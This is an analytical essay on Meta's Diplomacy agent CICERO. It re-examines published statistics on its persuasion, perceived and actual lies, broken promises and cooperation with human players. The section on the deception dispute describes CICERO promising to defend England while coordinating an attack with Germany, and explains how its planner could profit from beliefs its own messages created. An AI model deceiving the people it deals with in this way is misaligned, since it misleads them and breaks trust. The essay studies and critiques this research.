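France might have sent the same thank-you in all three cases, so the initial orders help tell them apart. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), for instance, presents cases as successful persuasion because a player's next orders match what another player asked for, but a match alone doesn't rule out that the player had already planned those moves.

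The initial orders are imperfect evidence of what a player would have done. A player in a hurry might enter a rough plan, then independently think of a better move that happens to match another player's suggestion. Writing a plan down may also make a player more likely to stick to it. These problems should not distort the comparison between human and CICERO senders much, because the same people received messages from both.

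### Finding suggestions in ordinary English

There were so many messages that Wongkamjan and colleagues needed a program to find the suggestions. They used abstract meaning representation (AMR), which turns a sentence into a graph of who does what. In the graph for England's offer to support Germany's move into Sweden, a "support" node connects to England as the supporter and to the German move as the action supported.

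To train the program, annotators labelled 8,878 utterances from earlier games between people. They could see who was writing to whom, the season and the board position, and they needed this context. About half of the utterances, such as "Lemme think about your idea", contained nothing to label. Only 598 contained complete information. The other 3,868 left something out, often the type, location or nationality of a unit, because players can see the map.

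A standard AMR parser scored only 22.8 out of 100 on Diplomacy messages under SMATCH, which measures the overlap between the parser's graph and an annotator's. Training it on such messages raised the score to 61.9. Adding each message's sender and recipient, replacing pronouns with country names and writing out abbreviated place names raised it to 66.6, though the parser still makes many errors.

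The complete persuasion detector, which combines the parser's output with the orders, had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72 in a check of around 4,800 messages. For every 100 real cases of persuasion, it would find 72 and add about 17 false ones, for a total of 89. The errors largely cancel out, so the overall count should be about right. However, the precision and recall are uncertain because persuasion is rare. A sample of that size would contain only about 36 cases of successful persuasion if it resembled the full set of messages.

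The paper does not give separate accuracy figures for messages from people and from CICERO. If the detector worked better on one than on the other, the comparison would be biased. But to create the whole gap, the detector would have to identify human successes at about twice the rate it identifies CICERO's, which seems unlikely. CICERO learned to write from human Diplomacy messages, so the parser should work fairly similarly on both.

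### The four success rates

People and CICERO both tried to persuade in around 8% of their messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues report the success rate and number of messages for each pairing, from which one can estimate how many attempts there were and how many succeeded.

| Sender and receiver | Messages | Estimated attempts | Success rate | Estimated successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 182 | 21.1% | 38 |
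| CICERO to person | 6,960 | 557 | 10.9% | 61 |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 412 | 8.6% | 35 |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 1,066 | 7.0% | 75 |

The headline comparison thus depends on roughly 38 successes by people and 61 by CICERO. If every attempt were independent of the others, the standard error of a success rate $p$ from $n$ attempts would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives a 95% range of about 15% to 27% for people persuading people and 8% to 14% for CICERO persuading people. The difference is about 10 percentage points, with a range of 4 to 17.

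The true uncertainty is larger because attempts within a game are not independent. Two human allies who keep taking each other's advice could account for several of the 38 successes, and one stubborn player could reject a dozen suggestions in a row. If this clustering made the data equivalent to half as many independent attempts, the range for the difference would be about 1 to 19 points. With a third as many, the range would include zero. The difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Resampling whole games instead of single messages would give a better estimate of that uncertainty.

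The success rate also doesn't account for how much CICERO wrote. Across the 24 games, there were roughly 140 cases of one person writing to another and 270 of a CICERO writing to a person. On the estimates above, a player changed about 0.27 moves per game at the suggestion of each human opponent and about 0.23 at the suggestion of each CICERO, which are too close to tell apart. CICERO succeeded less often but made more attempts, so over a whole game it may have influenced each person nearly as much as a human opponent did.

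Neither people nor CICERO had much influence by this measure. Together, all the copies of CICERO in a game changed about one move per human player. Wongkamjan and colleagues say their numbers are low because both people and CICERO discuss plans at length before settling on a move, and the detector checks only one message back. It can easily miss an idea that one player raises early and the other accepts after haggling.

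### How CICERO chooses what to suggest

Bakhtin and colleagues write that CICERO first narrows another player's possible orders to those it predicts are reasonably likely, then picks the one that is best for CICERO. Its planner does not look for the suggestion that would change the other player's plans the most.

"Reasonably likely" means at least a tenth as probable as the most probable option. Suppose that CICERO is England and gives Germany's fleet in the Skagerrak a 50% chance of moving to the North Sea, 30% of moving to Sweden, 16% of moving to Denmark and 4% of holding. The cutoff is 5%, so CICERO drops the hold. It then asks which of the remaining moves would help England most, given what England itself plans to do, and builds its message around Sweden. (In a real game, each option is a full set of orders for all of Germany's units.)

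The choice must also pass the same test in a second model, which predicts the moves people tend to discuss at that point in a conversation. If no option passes both tests, CICERO uses the second model's top choice.

The persuasion measure can miss useful messages. CICERO tends to suggest moves that the other player might well make anyway, and a suggestion that matches the player's initial orders scores zero. England's message may still be valuable, because Germany learns that support is coming and the two plans stay aligned. A player who is very good at anticipating allies could coordinate well all game and still have a persuasion rate near zero.

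Whether this explains CICERO's low rate depends on a number that Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report. Let $g$ be the share of suggestions that the receiver had already planned, and $c$ the share of the remaining suggestions that the receiver adopts. If every suggestion counts as an attempt, the success rate is

$$s = (1 - g) \times c$$

If people adopt 30% of the suggested moves they hadn't already planned, whoever suggests them, then human senders' 21.1% success rate would mean that receivers had already planned 30% of the moves suggested to them. For CICERO's 10.9% rate, that share would have to be 64%. CICERO would therefore need to suggest moves that receivers had already planned about twice as often as human players did.

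That is possible but seems high. The cutoff of a tenth is loose enough to allow many suggestions that the other player would probably not have thought of or chosen. Choosing the option that suits CICERO best also favours moves that the other player had less reason to plan. And because the second model imitates human conversation, CICERO's suggestions should not differ hugely from those of human players, who also often propose moves that their ally was likely to make. The rule may account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The researchers have the initial orders and the parsed suggestions, so they could calculate $g$ for both kinds of sender. The paper is unclear about whether they left already-planned moves out of the attempts. If they did, suggesting such moves would not lower CICERO's rate at all.

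One component of CICERO estimates how a message would affect its reader. CICERO drafts eight messages and, for each one, forecasts how the other player would act after reading it and how well CICERO's planned moves would then turn out. If the drafts differ enough in value, CICERO discards the worst three and picks at random from the other five. Bakhtin and colleagues set the threshold so that this would happen about 15% of the time. They used a random pick instead of always sending the highest-scoring draft to prevent large blunders without restricting the dialogue too much.

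CICERO avoided some of the worst messages but did not look for the best one, as a system built to persuade would. Its success rate is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive a differently designed agent could be.

When CICERO does change someone's mind, it may do so mainly by finding a good move for them. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example from a test game in which CICERO, playing France, tried to keep Tunis while Turkey insisted on having it. CICERO replied that Turkey could take Serbia and Rome instead. Turkey called them "impossible targets". CICERO then set out the fleet moves, from Greece to the Ionian Sea and then to the Tyrrhenian Sea, that would let Turkey capture Rome in the fall. Turkey conceded that these were good ideas.

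This is real persuasion, and a strong planner is well suited to it. But one of the paper's authors was playing Turkey, and the researchers chose the exchange as an example of success, so it shows that CICERO could persuade a player this way but not how often it did.

### Other reasons people might refuse

Because the players were looking for bots, some refusals may have had little to do with the message. If the player controlling Germany ignores an offer of support because they think England is a bot, the refusal counts against CICERO even if the offer was excellent and a person would have worded it the same way. The success rates don't distinguish refusals caused by distrust of bots from those caused by weak arguments.

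People were clearly more persuasive than CICERO only when the receiver was also a person. When the receiver was CICERO, people succeeded in 8.6% of their attempts and other copies of CICERO succeeded in 7.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. This comparison is a partial check on whether human messages were simply more persuasive. If they were, one might expect them to work better on CICERO too, since it has no bias for or against bots and does not try to identify them.

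This fits the idea that distrust of bots held CICERO back, but it has another explanation. People may persuade one another with apologies, jokes, flattery and appeals to loyalty, which CICERO's planner makes little use of. CICERO was also hard for anyone to persuade, and when nearly every attempt fails, differences in skill between senders are hard to detect. Jonathan May told Lee that CICERO "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying".

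People also had good strategic reasons to turn CICERO down. It was usually winning, and it finished with more supply centers on average than people did, whichever of the seven powers it played. Sensible players are wary of helping any leader. A person with four centers might reject an offer from a neighbor with nine that they would have accepted from a neighbor with five. Comparing only suggestions from powers of similar size would reduce the effect of this wariness on the results.

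CICERO and human players may also have differed in whom they tried to persuade. Under its rules in the league, CICERO tried to message every player at the start of each turn for the first two game-years. After that, it tried to contact a player whenever its plan involved either of them helping the other or both attacking the same opponent. If the version in the later study kept these rules, many of its suggestions went to players who had shown no interest in working with it. People sent fewer messages and could save their suggestions for those who seemed likely to listen. Their higher success rate would then partly reflect skill at choosing whom to persuade, not just at writing convincing messages.

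### Persuasion that takes longer than a turn

The measure covers one move in one turn, so it excludes much of what Diplomacy players would call persuasion. In another of Bakhtin and colleagues' test games, CICERO played Austria, and Italy asked whether it should attack Turkey or head west. CICERO recommended a "lepanto", a well-known plan in which Italy attacks Turkey by sea. Italy was willing but said it would need Austria's help the following year, which CICERO promised. If Italy then spent three years fighting Turkey, CICERO would have shaped Italy's whole game. The measure would capture this influence only if CICERO named a specific move for the current turn that Italy had not already planned.

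The formula also works poorly for agreements not to make a move. Neighbors often agree to keep their units out of a region between them so that both can send their armies elsewhere. Such a deal may be worth more than any single offer of support. But the formula checks for a suggested move among the final orders, and a player keeps this promise by leaving a move out.

These omissions lower the scores of both people and CICERO, but they probably lower people's scores more. CICERO considers only how a conversation will affect moves in the current turn, while a person can spend several turns winning someone over. A broader measure might therefore show a wider gap. This is a guess, though, and in the *lepanto* conversation CICERO did talk about long-term plans in a way that appealed to another player.

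### The comparison that is missing

Despite these objections, the study still shows that when people knew bots were in the game, they were less likely to adopt a new move after a suggestion from CICERO than after one from another person. "CICERO is less persuasive" is a fair summary if it means only that. The study is much weaker evidence that CICERO argued less well, and it can't show how persuasive CICERO was in the 2022 league, where its opponents had no warning about bots and nobody recorded their initial orders.

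Players recorded whether they thought each opponent was a bot. The researchers could therefore partly test how much distrust mattered by comparing CICERO's success with players who thought it was human to its success with players who did not. The result would be ambiguous, because a good message might both persuade a player and make CICERO seem human.

An experiment could avoid this by showing different people the same message in the same position, labelled as coming from a person for half of them and from a bot for the other half. Each participant would enter initial orders, read the message and then enter final orders. Using messages written by both people and CICERO would separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text:

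| | Labelled as a person's | Labelled as a bot's |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by a person** | Ordinary human persuasion | Shows how much the bot label costs a human writer |
| **Written by CICERO** | Shows how persuasive the text is without the bot label | CICERO's situation once players have identified it |

If CICERO's messages did as well as human ones under the same label, distrust would probably explain the gap. If they did worse under both labels, the messages themselves would explain it. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) already uses a fixed position to compare methods of persuasion between language models, so the approach is practical. Detecting a difference as large as 21% versus 11% would take about 200 attempts per version, or more if each participant judged several messages.

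The main drawback is that some of the labels would have to be false. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) offered CICERO's draft messages to human players as advice, which suggests a way to avoid this. When a player sends such a draft, the receiver gets CICERO's words from a real person, and nobody has to lie about who sent them. But players would send the drafts they liked best, so researchers would need to choose at random which drafts to send.

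## Perceived lies, actual lies and broken promises

People also suspected CICERO of lying more often than they suspected each other. In the 24 games where players knew bots were present, people marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages to them as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But when Wongkamjan and colleagues compared promises with orders, they found that CICERO broke promises to people about half as often per message as people broke promises to each other.

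| Sender and receiver | Messages | Receiver marked as a lie | Sender marked as a lie | Detected broken commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to person | 6,960 | 1,005 (14.4%) | No marks | 53 (0.76%) |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 162 (7.1%) | 45 (2.0%) | 35 (1.5%) |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | No marks | 273 (5.3%) | 63 (1.2%) |

The marks show that people distrusted CICERO. They are very poor evidence that it lied.

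### Checking promises against orders

If player *i* tells player *j* that it will make a move $a$, the study scores the promise as

$$\mathrm{BC} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \notin A^{i}_{\text{final}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $A^{i}_{\text{final}}$ is *i*'s final orders. Agreeing to another player's proposal counts as a promise.

The program that detects broken promises is much less accurate than the one that detects persuasion. In a check of 4,792 messages, experts found 28 lies. The program flagged 39 messages, including 20 of those 28, which gives a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.71. With so few cases, the true precision could easily be from about 0.36 to 0.66.

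Some of the false alarms came from the parser. In one game Italy promised to retreat from Serbia if it lost a fight there, and the parser took this as a promise to move to Serbia. The program also misses promises that name no move. When CICERO, playing Turkey, proposed an alliance to a human Italy, Italy lied by replying "Of course!", but the exchange contained no order for the program to check.

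These errors could have made the gap between CICERO and people look smaller or larger than it was. The 19 false alarms were 0.4% of the messages checked. If they were equally common among all senders, removing them would leave about 0.4% for CICERO's messages to people and 1.1% for people's messages to each other, a wider relative gap than the published one. If the parser made most of its errors on people's looser writing, the gap would shrink. It would disappear only if a flag on a CICERO message were about twice as likely to be correct as a flag on a person's message.

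The difference between 0.76% and 1.5% is also uncertain because the counts are small. If every message is treated as independent, the 95% range for the difference is roughly 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points. That range would reach zero if clustering within games halved the effective sample.

The study also makes CICERO look better by dividing broken promises by all messages, including greetings and questions, which gives a talkative player a lower rate than a terse one who breaks the same number of promises. Per game, each CICERO broke about 0.20 detected promises to each person, and each human opponent broke about 0.25. CICERO was probably no worse than people at keeping its word, but the evidence that it was better is weak.

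### The lies that people admitted

People marked 273 of their messages to CICERO and 45 of their messages to other people as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both counts by all 7,395 messages that people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6% and makes people look six times as likely to lie to CICERO as to other people.

But people sent more than twice as many messages to CICERO as to each other, so they had more than twice as many chances to lie to it. Dividing by the messages each kind of receiver actually got gives about 5.3% for CICERO and 2.0% for people. (The counts for the two kinds of receiver add up to slightly more than 7,395, which makes no practical difference.)

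The conclusion still holds, but in a weaker form. Per message, people lied to CICERO about 2.7 times as often as they lied to each other, a gap large enough to remain even with considerable clustering in the data. People were also less honest with each other than the published 0.6% suggests.

People broke promises about moves slightly less often with CICERO than with each other, so most of the extra lies they told CICERO were apparently of another kind. They may have been lies about relationships, like Italy's acceptance of the alliance. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that such lies are common and suggest that players lied more to CICERO because they thought it would not hold a grudge.

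### How little the marks agree

Between people, receivers marked 162 messages as lies and senders admitted to 45, but only five messages were in both groups. Wongkamjan and colleagues report this overlap as 0.2% of all messages between people, which is hard to interpret because most messages were not lies. Comparing the overlap with each group is more informative. Receivers caught 11% of the 45 lies, and 3% of their 162 accusations were right.

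A player who marked 7.1% of messages at random would have caught about three of the 45. Five is hardly better.

Experts then relabelled messages from four of the games, and their labels fit the players' marks no better.

| Messages | Marked as lies by the player | Lies according to the experts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,611 that people sent | 75 | 16 | 3 |
| 1,868 that people received | 289 | 12 | 5 |

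Receivers did a little better here than in the messages between people. They marked about 15% of all the messages in the sample as lies, including five of the 12 that experts called lies. Random marking at that rate would have caught about two. Experts disagreed with receivers on the other 284 of the 289 messages they marked.

When players and experts disagree about whether a sent message was a lie, it seems wrong to assume that the players are mistaken, though Wongkamjan and colleagues lean towards that view. A sender knows whether they meant what they wrote, while an expert has to work it out from the text and the orders. Players also used a broad definition of lying that included hedging about alliances and false claims about third parties. Many of the 72 messages that only the senders called lies may well have been lies that had no visible effect on the board.

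Experts called 13 messages lies when the senders did not, but some of these senders may have changed their minds after writing. In one of the study's examples, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear and marked its answer as true, then moved into Burgundy. In another, England wrote that it was holding London, which it also marked as true, then sent the army to Edinburgh.

The rate of perceived lies is therefore a poor measure of how much a sender lied. Even an attentive reader may not be able to detect lies from the messages alone. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) instead tries to detect deceptive proposals from the game position, using a reward model taken from CICERO.

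### How CICERO was built to be honest

People lie in Diplomacy, so CICERO's designers faced the problem that a model trained on human games will learn to lie too. Suppose a player in the training data wrote "I won't attack Belgium" and then attacked it. If the researchers had labelled that message with the player's real move, the model would have learned to associate attacking Belgium with promising not to.

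Bakhtin and colleagues instead labelled each message with the moves its words implied. They removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceitful, then trained a separate model to predict orders from the remaining conversations. To find those turns, they estimated how likely a player was to write something like "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next turn. To label a message, they gave the model the conversation only up to that message, plus an invented line in which both players confirmed their orders. In a small test, the model's labels matched the content of the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

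The false promise about Belgium should then carry the label "no attack on Belgium". The language model learns to put a stated plan into words, and during a game the planner supplies CICERO's actual plan, so CICERO should not promise peace when it intends to attack.

The method allows CICERO to withhold information. Bakhtin and colleagues worried that it would tell its victims about coming attacks, which is one reason it discards some draft messages likely to hurt its position. Andrew Goff, a leading Diplomacy player who worked on CICERO, said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that it did not volunteer information without a purpose but usually answered specific questions honestly, and that it played better when it did not lie. Vice gives no figures for this.

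The more serious gap is that CICERO replans after every message, and a promise it has already made has little hold on the new plan. It chooses its own orders by

$$a_i = \arg\max_{a}\; \big[\, u_i(a, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a) \,\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.003$$

As before, $u_i$ is the expected value of the position and $\tau_i$ is the forecast of what a person would do. A promise raises $\tau_i$ for the promised move, which gives CICERO a small incentive to keep its word. Suppose a promise makes supporting England 100 times as likely as attacking it. The bonus for keeping the promise is then 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014. If $u_i$ is a share of the game's points, as seems likely, CICERO will attack whenever that raises its expected score by more than 1.4 percentage points. The model that estimates $u_i$ takes only the board as input, so its estimates don't account for the harm from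 a reputation for breaking promises.

CICERO's planner selects only the moves for the current turn. A model that imitates people supplies the intended moves for later turns. When CICERO promises peace for next year, the promise therefore reflects what a person might do, not moves the planner has selected.

### The dispute over deception

Bakhtin and colleagues described CICERO as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". On Reddit, MetaAI_Official wrote that CICERO might change its planned moves but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, wrote on Twitter that it was designed never to "intentionally backstab".

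Park and colleagues searched the published game transcripts and rejected these claims. In their main example, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that CICERO cannot have changed its mind, because it planned the attack before making its promise to England.

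They also report that in the same game, CICERO agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops and soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. In another game, it played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, CICERO answered that it had expected Russia to "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then turn on Austria. Park and colleagues also count the excuse about the girlfriend, which the honesty method couldn't have prevented, because an intent contains only moves.

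The criticism spread widely. When the survey appeared in the journal *Patterns*, Park told Courthouse News that Meta's AI "had learned to be a master of deception". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, repeats the charge that CICERO planned fake alliances. Meta told the press that its researchers had trained the models solely to play Diplomacy, which does not address the examples.

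The LessWrong essay *We need to talk about Cicero* answers both sides more fully. It concedes that the North Sea messages are technically compatible with Meta's account. CICERO could have planned to attack with Germany, switched to supporting England, and switched back, with each message true when it was written. But the essay calls this an absurd way to think about deception, because what matters is how CICERO's words and moves affected the other player. It compares two people looking for a flat. One lets a friend believe they will live together after already signing for another place. The other signs in good faith and later gets a dream job in another town. Only the first deceives the friend, but the second should still warn the friend promptly, and the essay says CICERO never gave such warnings.

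The essay also objects to Park and colleagues' test for an honest commitment, which requires a player to mean the promise and then keep it. By that test, the person with the new job made a dishonest commitment. The objection is right, because the second requirement measures reliability. Reliability is worth measuring, but the France player who moved into Burgundy after marking the promise as true was not necessarily dishonest.

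Much of the dispute depends on whether deception requires intent. On the traditional definition, a liar says something they believe to be false so that the listener will believe it. It is hard to accuse CICERO of lying in this sense, because it has no component that chooses a false belief for England to hold and then looks for words to produce it. Park and colleagues drop the intent requirement and say that a system deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs to promote some outcome other than the truth. They add that the practical question is whether people would call the same behavior deceptive in a human.

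By that standard, the North Sea episode is deception. If a human playing France had sent those messages in that order, England would not have accepted any defense.

CICERO's design also suggests how such episodes could arise without a plan to deceive. CICERO forecasts each player's moves from its own conversation with that player, and Bakhtin and colleagues designed the forecast for a victim to reflect the victim's ignorance of a coming attack. Suppose CICERO sincerely promises to support England. It now expects England to feel safe and leave the North Sea exposed, which makes an attack more profitable than it was before the promise. CICERO replans and attacks. A draft warning England would lower the value of the attack, so the filter would be more likely to remove it. This is an inference from the design, and nobody has traced these steps in CICERO's logs for that game. It does show that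 a player can act dishonestly even if each message is honest when sent, because its planner can profit from beliefs that earlier messages created.

"Premeditated" still overstates the evidence. Park and colleagues infer a lasting plan from the order of the messages, but CICERO's plan could have changed between them, or the language model could have written something inconsistent with the plan. Their description of CICERO as "an expert liar" has even less support. They collected striking cases without reporting how common these were or how often people did the same. The comparison with people is weak, but it is evidence against that description, and Jonathan May told Lee that CICERO "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous". CICERO's big win in the North Sea game doesn't show that the deception worked, since CICERO usually won anyway.

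Meta's description of CICERO is accurate if "honest" means that a message usually matches what CICERO plans to do when it sends it. But most people would expect an honest ally to tell them about a change of plan before attacking, and by that standard the description is misleading.

### Why people distrusted CICERO

If human players had marked CICERO's messages as lies at the same rate as each other's, they would have marked about 495, roughly 510 fewer than the 1,005 they did mark.

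Broken promises can directly account for only a few of the extra marks. The program detected 53, so each would have had to produce nearly ten extra marks to account for them all. That is possible, because a player who has been attacked may stop believing anything the attacker writes, and each CICERO sent each person about 26 messages a game. But human opponents broke nearly as many promises per game and were not distrusted as much.

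Mistakes probably explain more, because a message that gets the board wrong can easily look like a lie. In Bakhtin and colleagues' expert review, 13% of CICERO's unfiltered messages were inconsistent with the state of the game, and in a separate test the main filter caught 83% of nonsense messages. From these figures, about 2% of its messages, or 150 in the later study, may have reached people with such an error. Messages that contradicted CICERO's own plan might add another 50. Even if people marked every one of these messages as a lie, they would account for less than half of the extra marks. The total may also be too high, because the experts reviewed positions they had picked for being interesting.

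The rest probably has more to do with who sent the messages. People may have refused CICERO's suggestions because they were suspicious of bots and wary of a player who was winning, and both attitudes would also make its promises harder to believe.

The players' guesses about who was a bot could help here too. If players marked many more of a power's messages as lies after they first identified it as a bot, while its errors and size stayed about the same, suspicion of bots would be the likely cause. However, a message that looked like a lie may have led them to that guess.

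## Cooperation, reciprocity and what players said about working with CICERO

People can work with a player they don't fully trust if the next move suits them both, and the orders from the 2022 league show how often they did so with CICERO. It gave other players about as many supports per game as people gave, but it took part in fewer supports that matched a move the other unit made. In the later games, players who knew about the bots rated them harder to make plans with than "other players". None of this directly measures loyalty over several turns. The case that CICERO was a poor long-term ally rests mainly on its design, an expert's remark and one published game.

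### Supports in the league games

Bakhtin and colleagues counted the support orders players gave one another in CICERO's 40 league games. They compared CICERO's actual orders with two hypothetical sets. The first was the orders CICERO would have given at the start of each turn, before that turn's conversation. The second came from Diplodocus, a strong no-press Diplomacy agent that ignores messages.

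| Average per game | Supports given to other players | Supports given for another player's move | Supports for a move that took place, given or received | Supports that changed the result, given or received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 6.875 | 4.075 | 2.600 | 1.475 |
| CICERO before the turn's talk | 5.775 | 3.550 | 2.075 | 1.100 |
| Diplodocus | 7.375 | 3.625 | 1.575 | 0.975 |
| Human players | 6.921 | 4.800 | 3.514 | 1.721 |

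The first column counts every support order for a foreign unit. Such an order can help the unit either to stay where it is or to move, and the second column counts only supports for a move. The third counts those where the other player did order the move, as when England supports the German fleet into Sweden and the fleet goes there. The last counts supports of either kind without which the turn would have ended differently. (The caption calls this last figure a percentage, but the numbers are counts.)

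The first two columns cover only what a player gave, while the other two also cover what the player received. The support into Sweden would appear there in both England's and Germany's totals. Figures within a column can be compared, but dividing 2.600 by 4.075 doesn't give CICERO's success rate, because some of the 2.600 were supports that people gave to CICERO.

CICERO and people have almost identical figures in the first column, but they gave different kinds of help. Subtracting the second column from the first shows that CICERO gave 2.8 supports per game to units holding their position, while people gave 2.1. This kind of support takes little planning, since the neighbor only has to leave the unit where it is. CICERO gave less of the kind that requires two players to agree on a move.

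The gap is wider for supports that matched a real move. CICERO took part in 2.6 of these per game, about a quarter fewer than the human average of 3.5. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. CICERO's figure comes from 104 supports, which would give a 95% range of about 2.1 to 3.1 if each were independent, but the true range is wider because allies tend to support each other repeatedly. The human average may also be slightly too low. An average of 3.514 can't come from dividing a whole number of supports by the 240 human seats, but it can come from all 280 seats. If it includes CICERO's seats, the average for people alone is about 3.67.

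For supports that changed a result, CICERO was only about a seventh below the human average. Its figure is based on 59 supports, too few to tell whether the gap is due to chance. CICERO clearly missed some joint moves, but it may not have missed many that would have changed a result.

The orders CICERO planned before each turn's conversation would have produced 2.075 matching supports per game. Changing its plans during the conversation added about half a support per game, or 21 over the 40 games. The full effect of talking could be larger, because both figures use the moves people made after talking to CICERO, and some of those people had planned around what it told them. The comparison can't show which supports they would have offered if CICERO had been silent.

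The low total could mean that CICERO misjudged what people would do, or that people helped it less often than they helped each other. Separating the supports it gave from those it received would show which. It would also test the claim in Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), that people "often favored working with CICERO" over other human players. Meta gives no figures for this. The order records are weak evidence against it, because one would expect a favorite partner to take part in more joint moves than average. But players can also cooperate without supports, for instance by leaving a border empty, and the table doesn't cover that.

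### What players said in the survey

Wongkamjan and colleagues asked the people in their 24 games to rate a set of statements from 1 to 5, where a higher number meant stronger agreement. All of these players knew that bots were present. Six of the statements drew 42 responses each, and the published percentages convert into these counts:

| Statement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
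| I was able to make plans with other players | 3 | 10 | 15 | 6 | 8 | 3.1 |
| I was able to make plans with the AIs | 9 | 13 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Human players communicated transparently | 3 | 6 | 14 | 15 | 4 | 3.3 |
| AI players communicated transparently | 5 | 11 | 19 | 4 | 3 | 2.7 |
| I enjoy talking with the AIs | 6 | 16 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| I am able to identify all AIs | 4 | 10 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 3.0 |

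Players disagreed that they could make plans with the AIs in 22 of 42 responses, compared with 13 responses about other players. The counts for agreement were closer, with 12 responses about the AIs and 14 about other players.

The average ratings differ by about half a point for both planning and transparency. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the 95% range for the planning gap would run from about zero to one point, and the range for transparency would be similar but just exclude zero. The same people presumably answered both questions, so comparing each person's two answers would be more precise. The planning result is also harder to interpret because the phrase "other players" could include the bots.

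In six responses, players agreed that they enjoyed talking with the AIs, and in 22 they disagreed. The survey had no matching statement about talking with people. Having to mark every message while playing may explain some of the displeasure.

These ratings also depend on players knowing which opponents were AIs, and only 12 responses expressed confidence about identifying them all. The paper doesn't say whether the organizers revealed the bots before the survey. If they didn't, a player who assumed the unhelpful opponents were the bots would have rated the AIs as unhelpful regardless of how CICERO behaved.

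Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that players found people more transparent and "more strategically cooperative" than CICERO. The ratings support the claim about transparency fairly well but the claim about cooperation only loosely, because the closest statement players rated was about making plans. Answers to the survey's free-text questions may have provided more evidence. A seventh statement, "I am really good at Diplomacy", drew only 25 responses, and its published percentages add up to 84, so it does little to show whether weaker players had more trouble working with CICERO.

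### Coordinating for a turn and staying allies

None of the published statements covered whether CICERO returned favors or held grudges. Reciprocity means returning help and punishing betrayal. It depends on what another player did earlier, and it can require a sacrifice now. Coordinating a single turn requires only two plans that fit together, as England's and Germany's might over Sweden. Reciprocity would be Germany returning the favor a year later even though this weakened its own position, or England giving up a supply center to punish a broken promise.

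CICERO can look reciprocal within a turn. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a position in which CICERO, playing France, proposes to end its fight with England, and they show how it responds to three possible replies. If England agrees to withdraw in return for a French withdrawal, CICERO estimates an 85% chance that England will keep its word and pulls its fleet back. If England answers that it can't trust France after fighting all game, CICERO estimates about a 90% chance that England will attack, and it attacks Edinburgh. If England asks France to abandon Kiel and Holland too, CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast.

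This is flexible and sensible play, but CICERO withdraws because it predicts that England will withdraw, not because it is repaying England. If a better move appeared next turn, it would have little reason to keep the peace.

A deal shown on the project's web page, Meta AI's *AI at Meta presents Cicero*, comes closer to reciprocity. CICERO, playing Germany, wanted France to give back Munich and leave Holland alone. France agreed to leave Munich if it could have Liverpool and CICERO would not attack London. CICERO accepted, and France said it would withdraw in the fall. Each promise depended on the other, and the deal extended beyond the current turn. But the two sides had settled the terms in advance. The page also doesn't show the later orders, so readers can't tell whether CICERO kept its side of the deal.

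Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO plans one turn at a time and has no model of how its messages affect a relationship, which probably explains any weakness here.

History still affects CICERO's choices in two ways. Its forecasts use past messages and recent orders, so it may well predict that a betrayed Italy will attack next turn. But before the betrayal, it doesn't count Italy's future anger against the move. The model that values positions also learned from simulated games in which players coordinated much as people do through private talks. A board on which Austria and Italy usually cooperate may therefore get a high value when CICERO plays Austria. But that value reflects how Italy usually behaves in such a position, not whether this Italy is grateful or furious.

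Meta's announcement says CICERO can deduce that it will need a certain player later in the game and then craft a strategy to win that person's favor. The planner described in the research article has no step that does this. The language model could still write messages as if CICERO had such a strategy, because people in its training games often courted allies.

A conversation on the project page shows how hard it is to tell whether CICERO was thinking about the alliance or just comparing boards after one turn. Italy offers CICERO, playing Austria, support into the Aegean Sea. CICERO asks Italy to sail to the Eastern Mediterranean instead, and Italy agrees. Meta explains that the move committed Italy more deeply to the alliance and left Austria less exposed. A careful human ally might have made the request for those reasons, but a planner that compares boards after one turn could have made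 it too, because Austria is better off when Italy's fleet is closer to Turkey and farther from Austria.

Wongkamjan and colleagues describe CICERO's communication as "more transactional" than that of top human players, who rely on building alliances. That description fits CICERO's design, but their study did not measure alliances. They left tracking relationships to future work because they would first need to collect data on them from human players.

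### Expert praise for a player without grudges

Most of the expert praise for CICERO as an ally comes from Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion and a co-author of the CICERO article. Meta AI's gameplay page has clips in which he and the researchers discuss CICERO's patience, focus and empathy, and how it chooses and negotiates alliances. In another clip, CICERO uses its relationships with other players to keep an ally in check. Goff knows the game far better than most judges, but he helped build the system, and Meta chose the clips.

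Kotaku quoted him as saying that many human players soften their approach or "start getting motivated by revenge and CICERO never does that". He called CICERO ruthless in carrying out its strategy, but not in a way that annoys other players.

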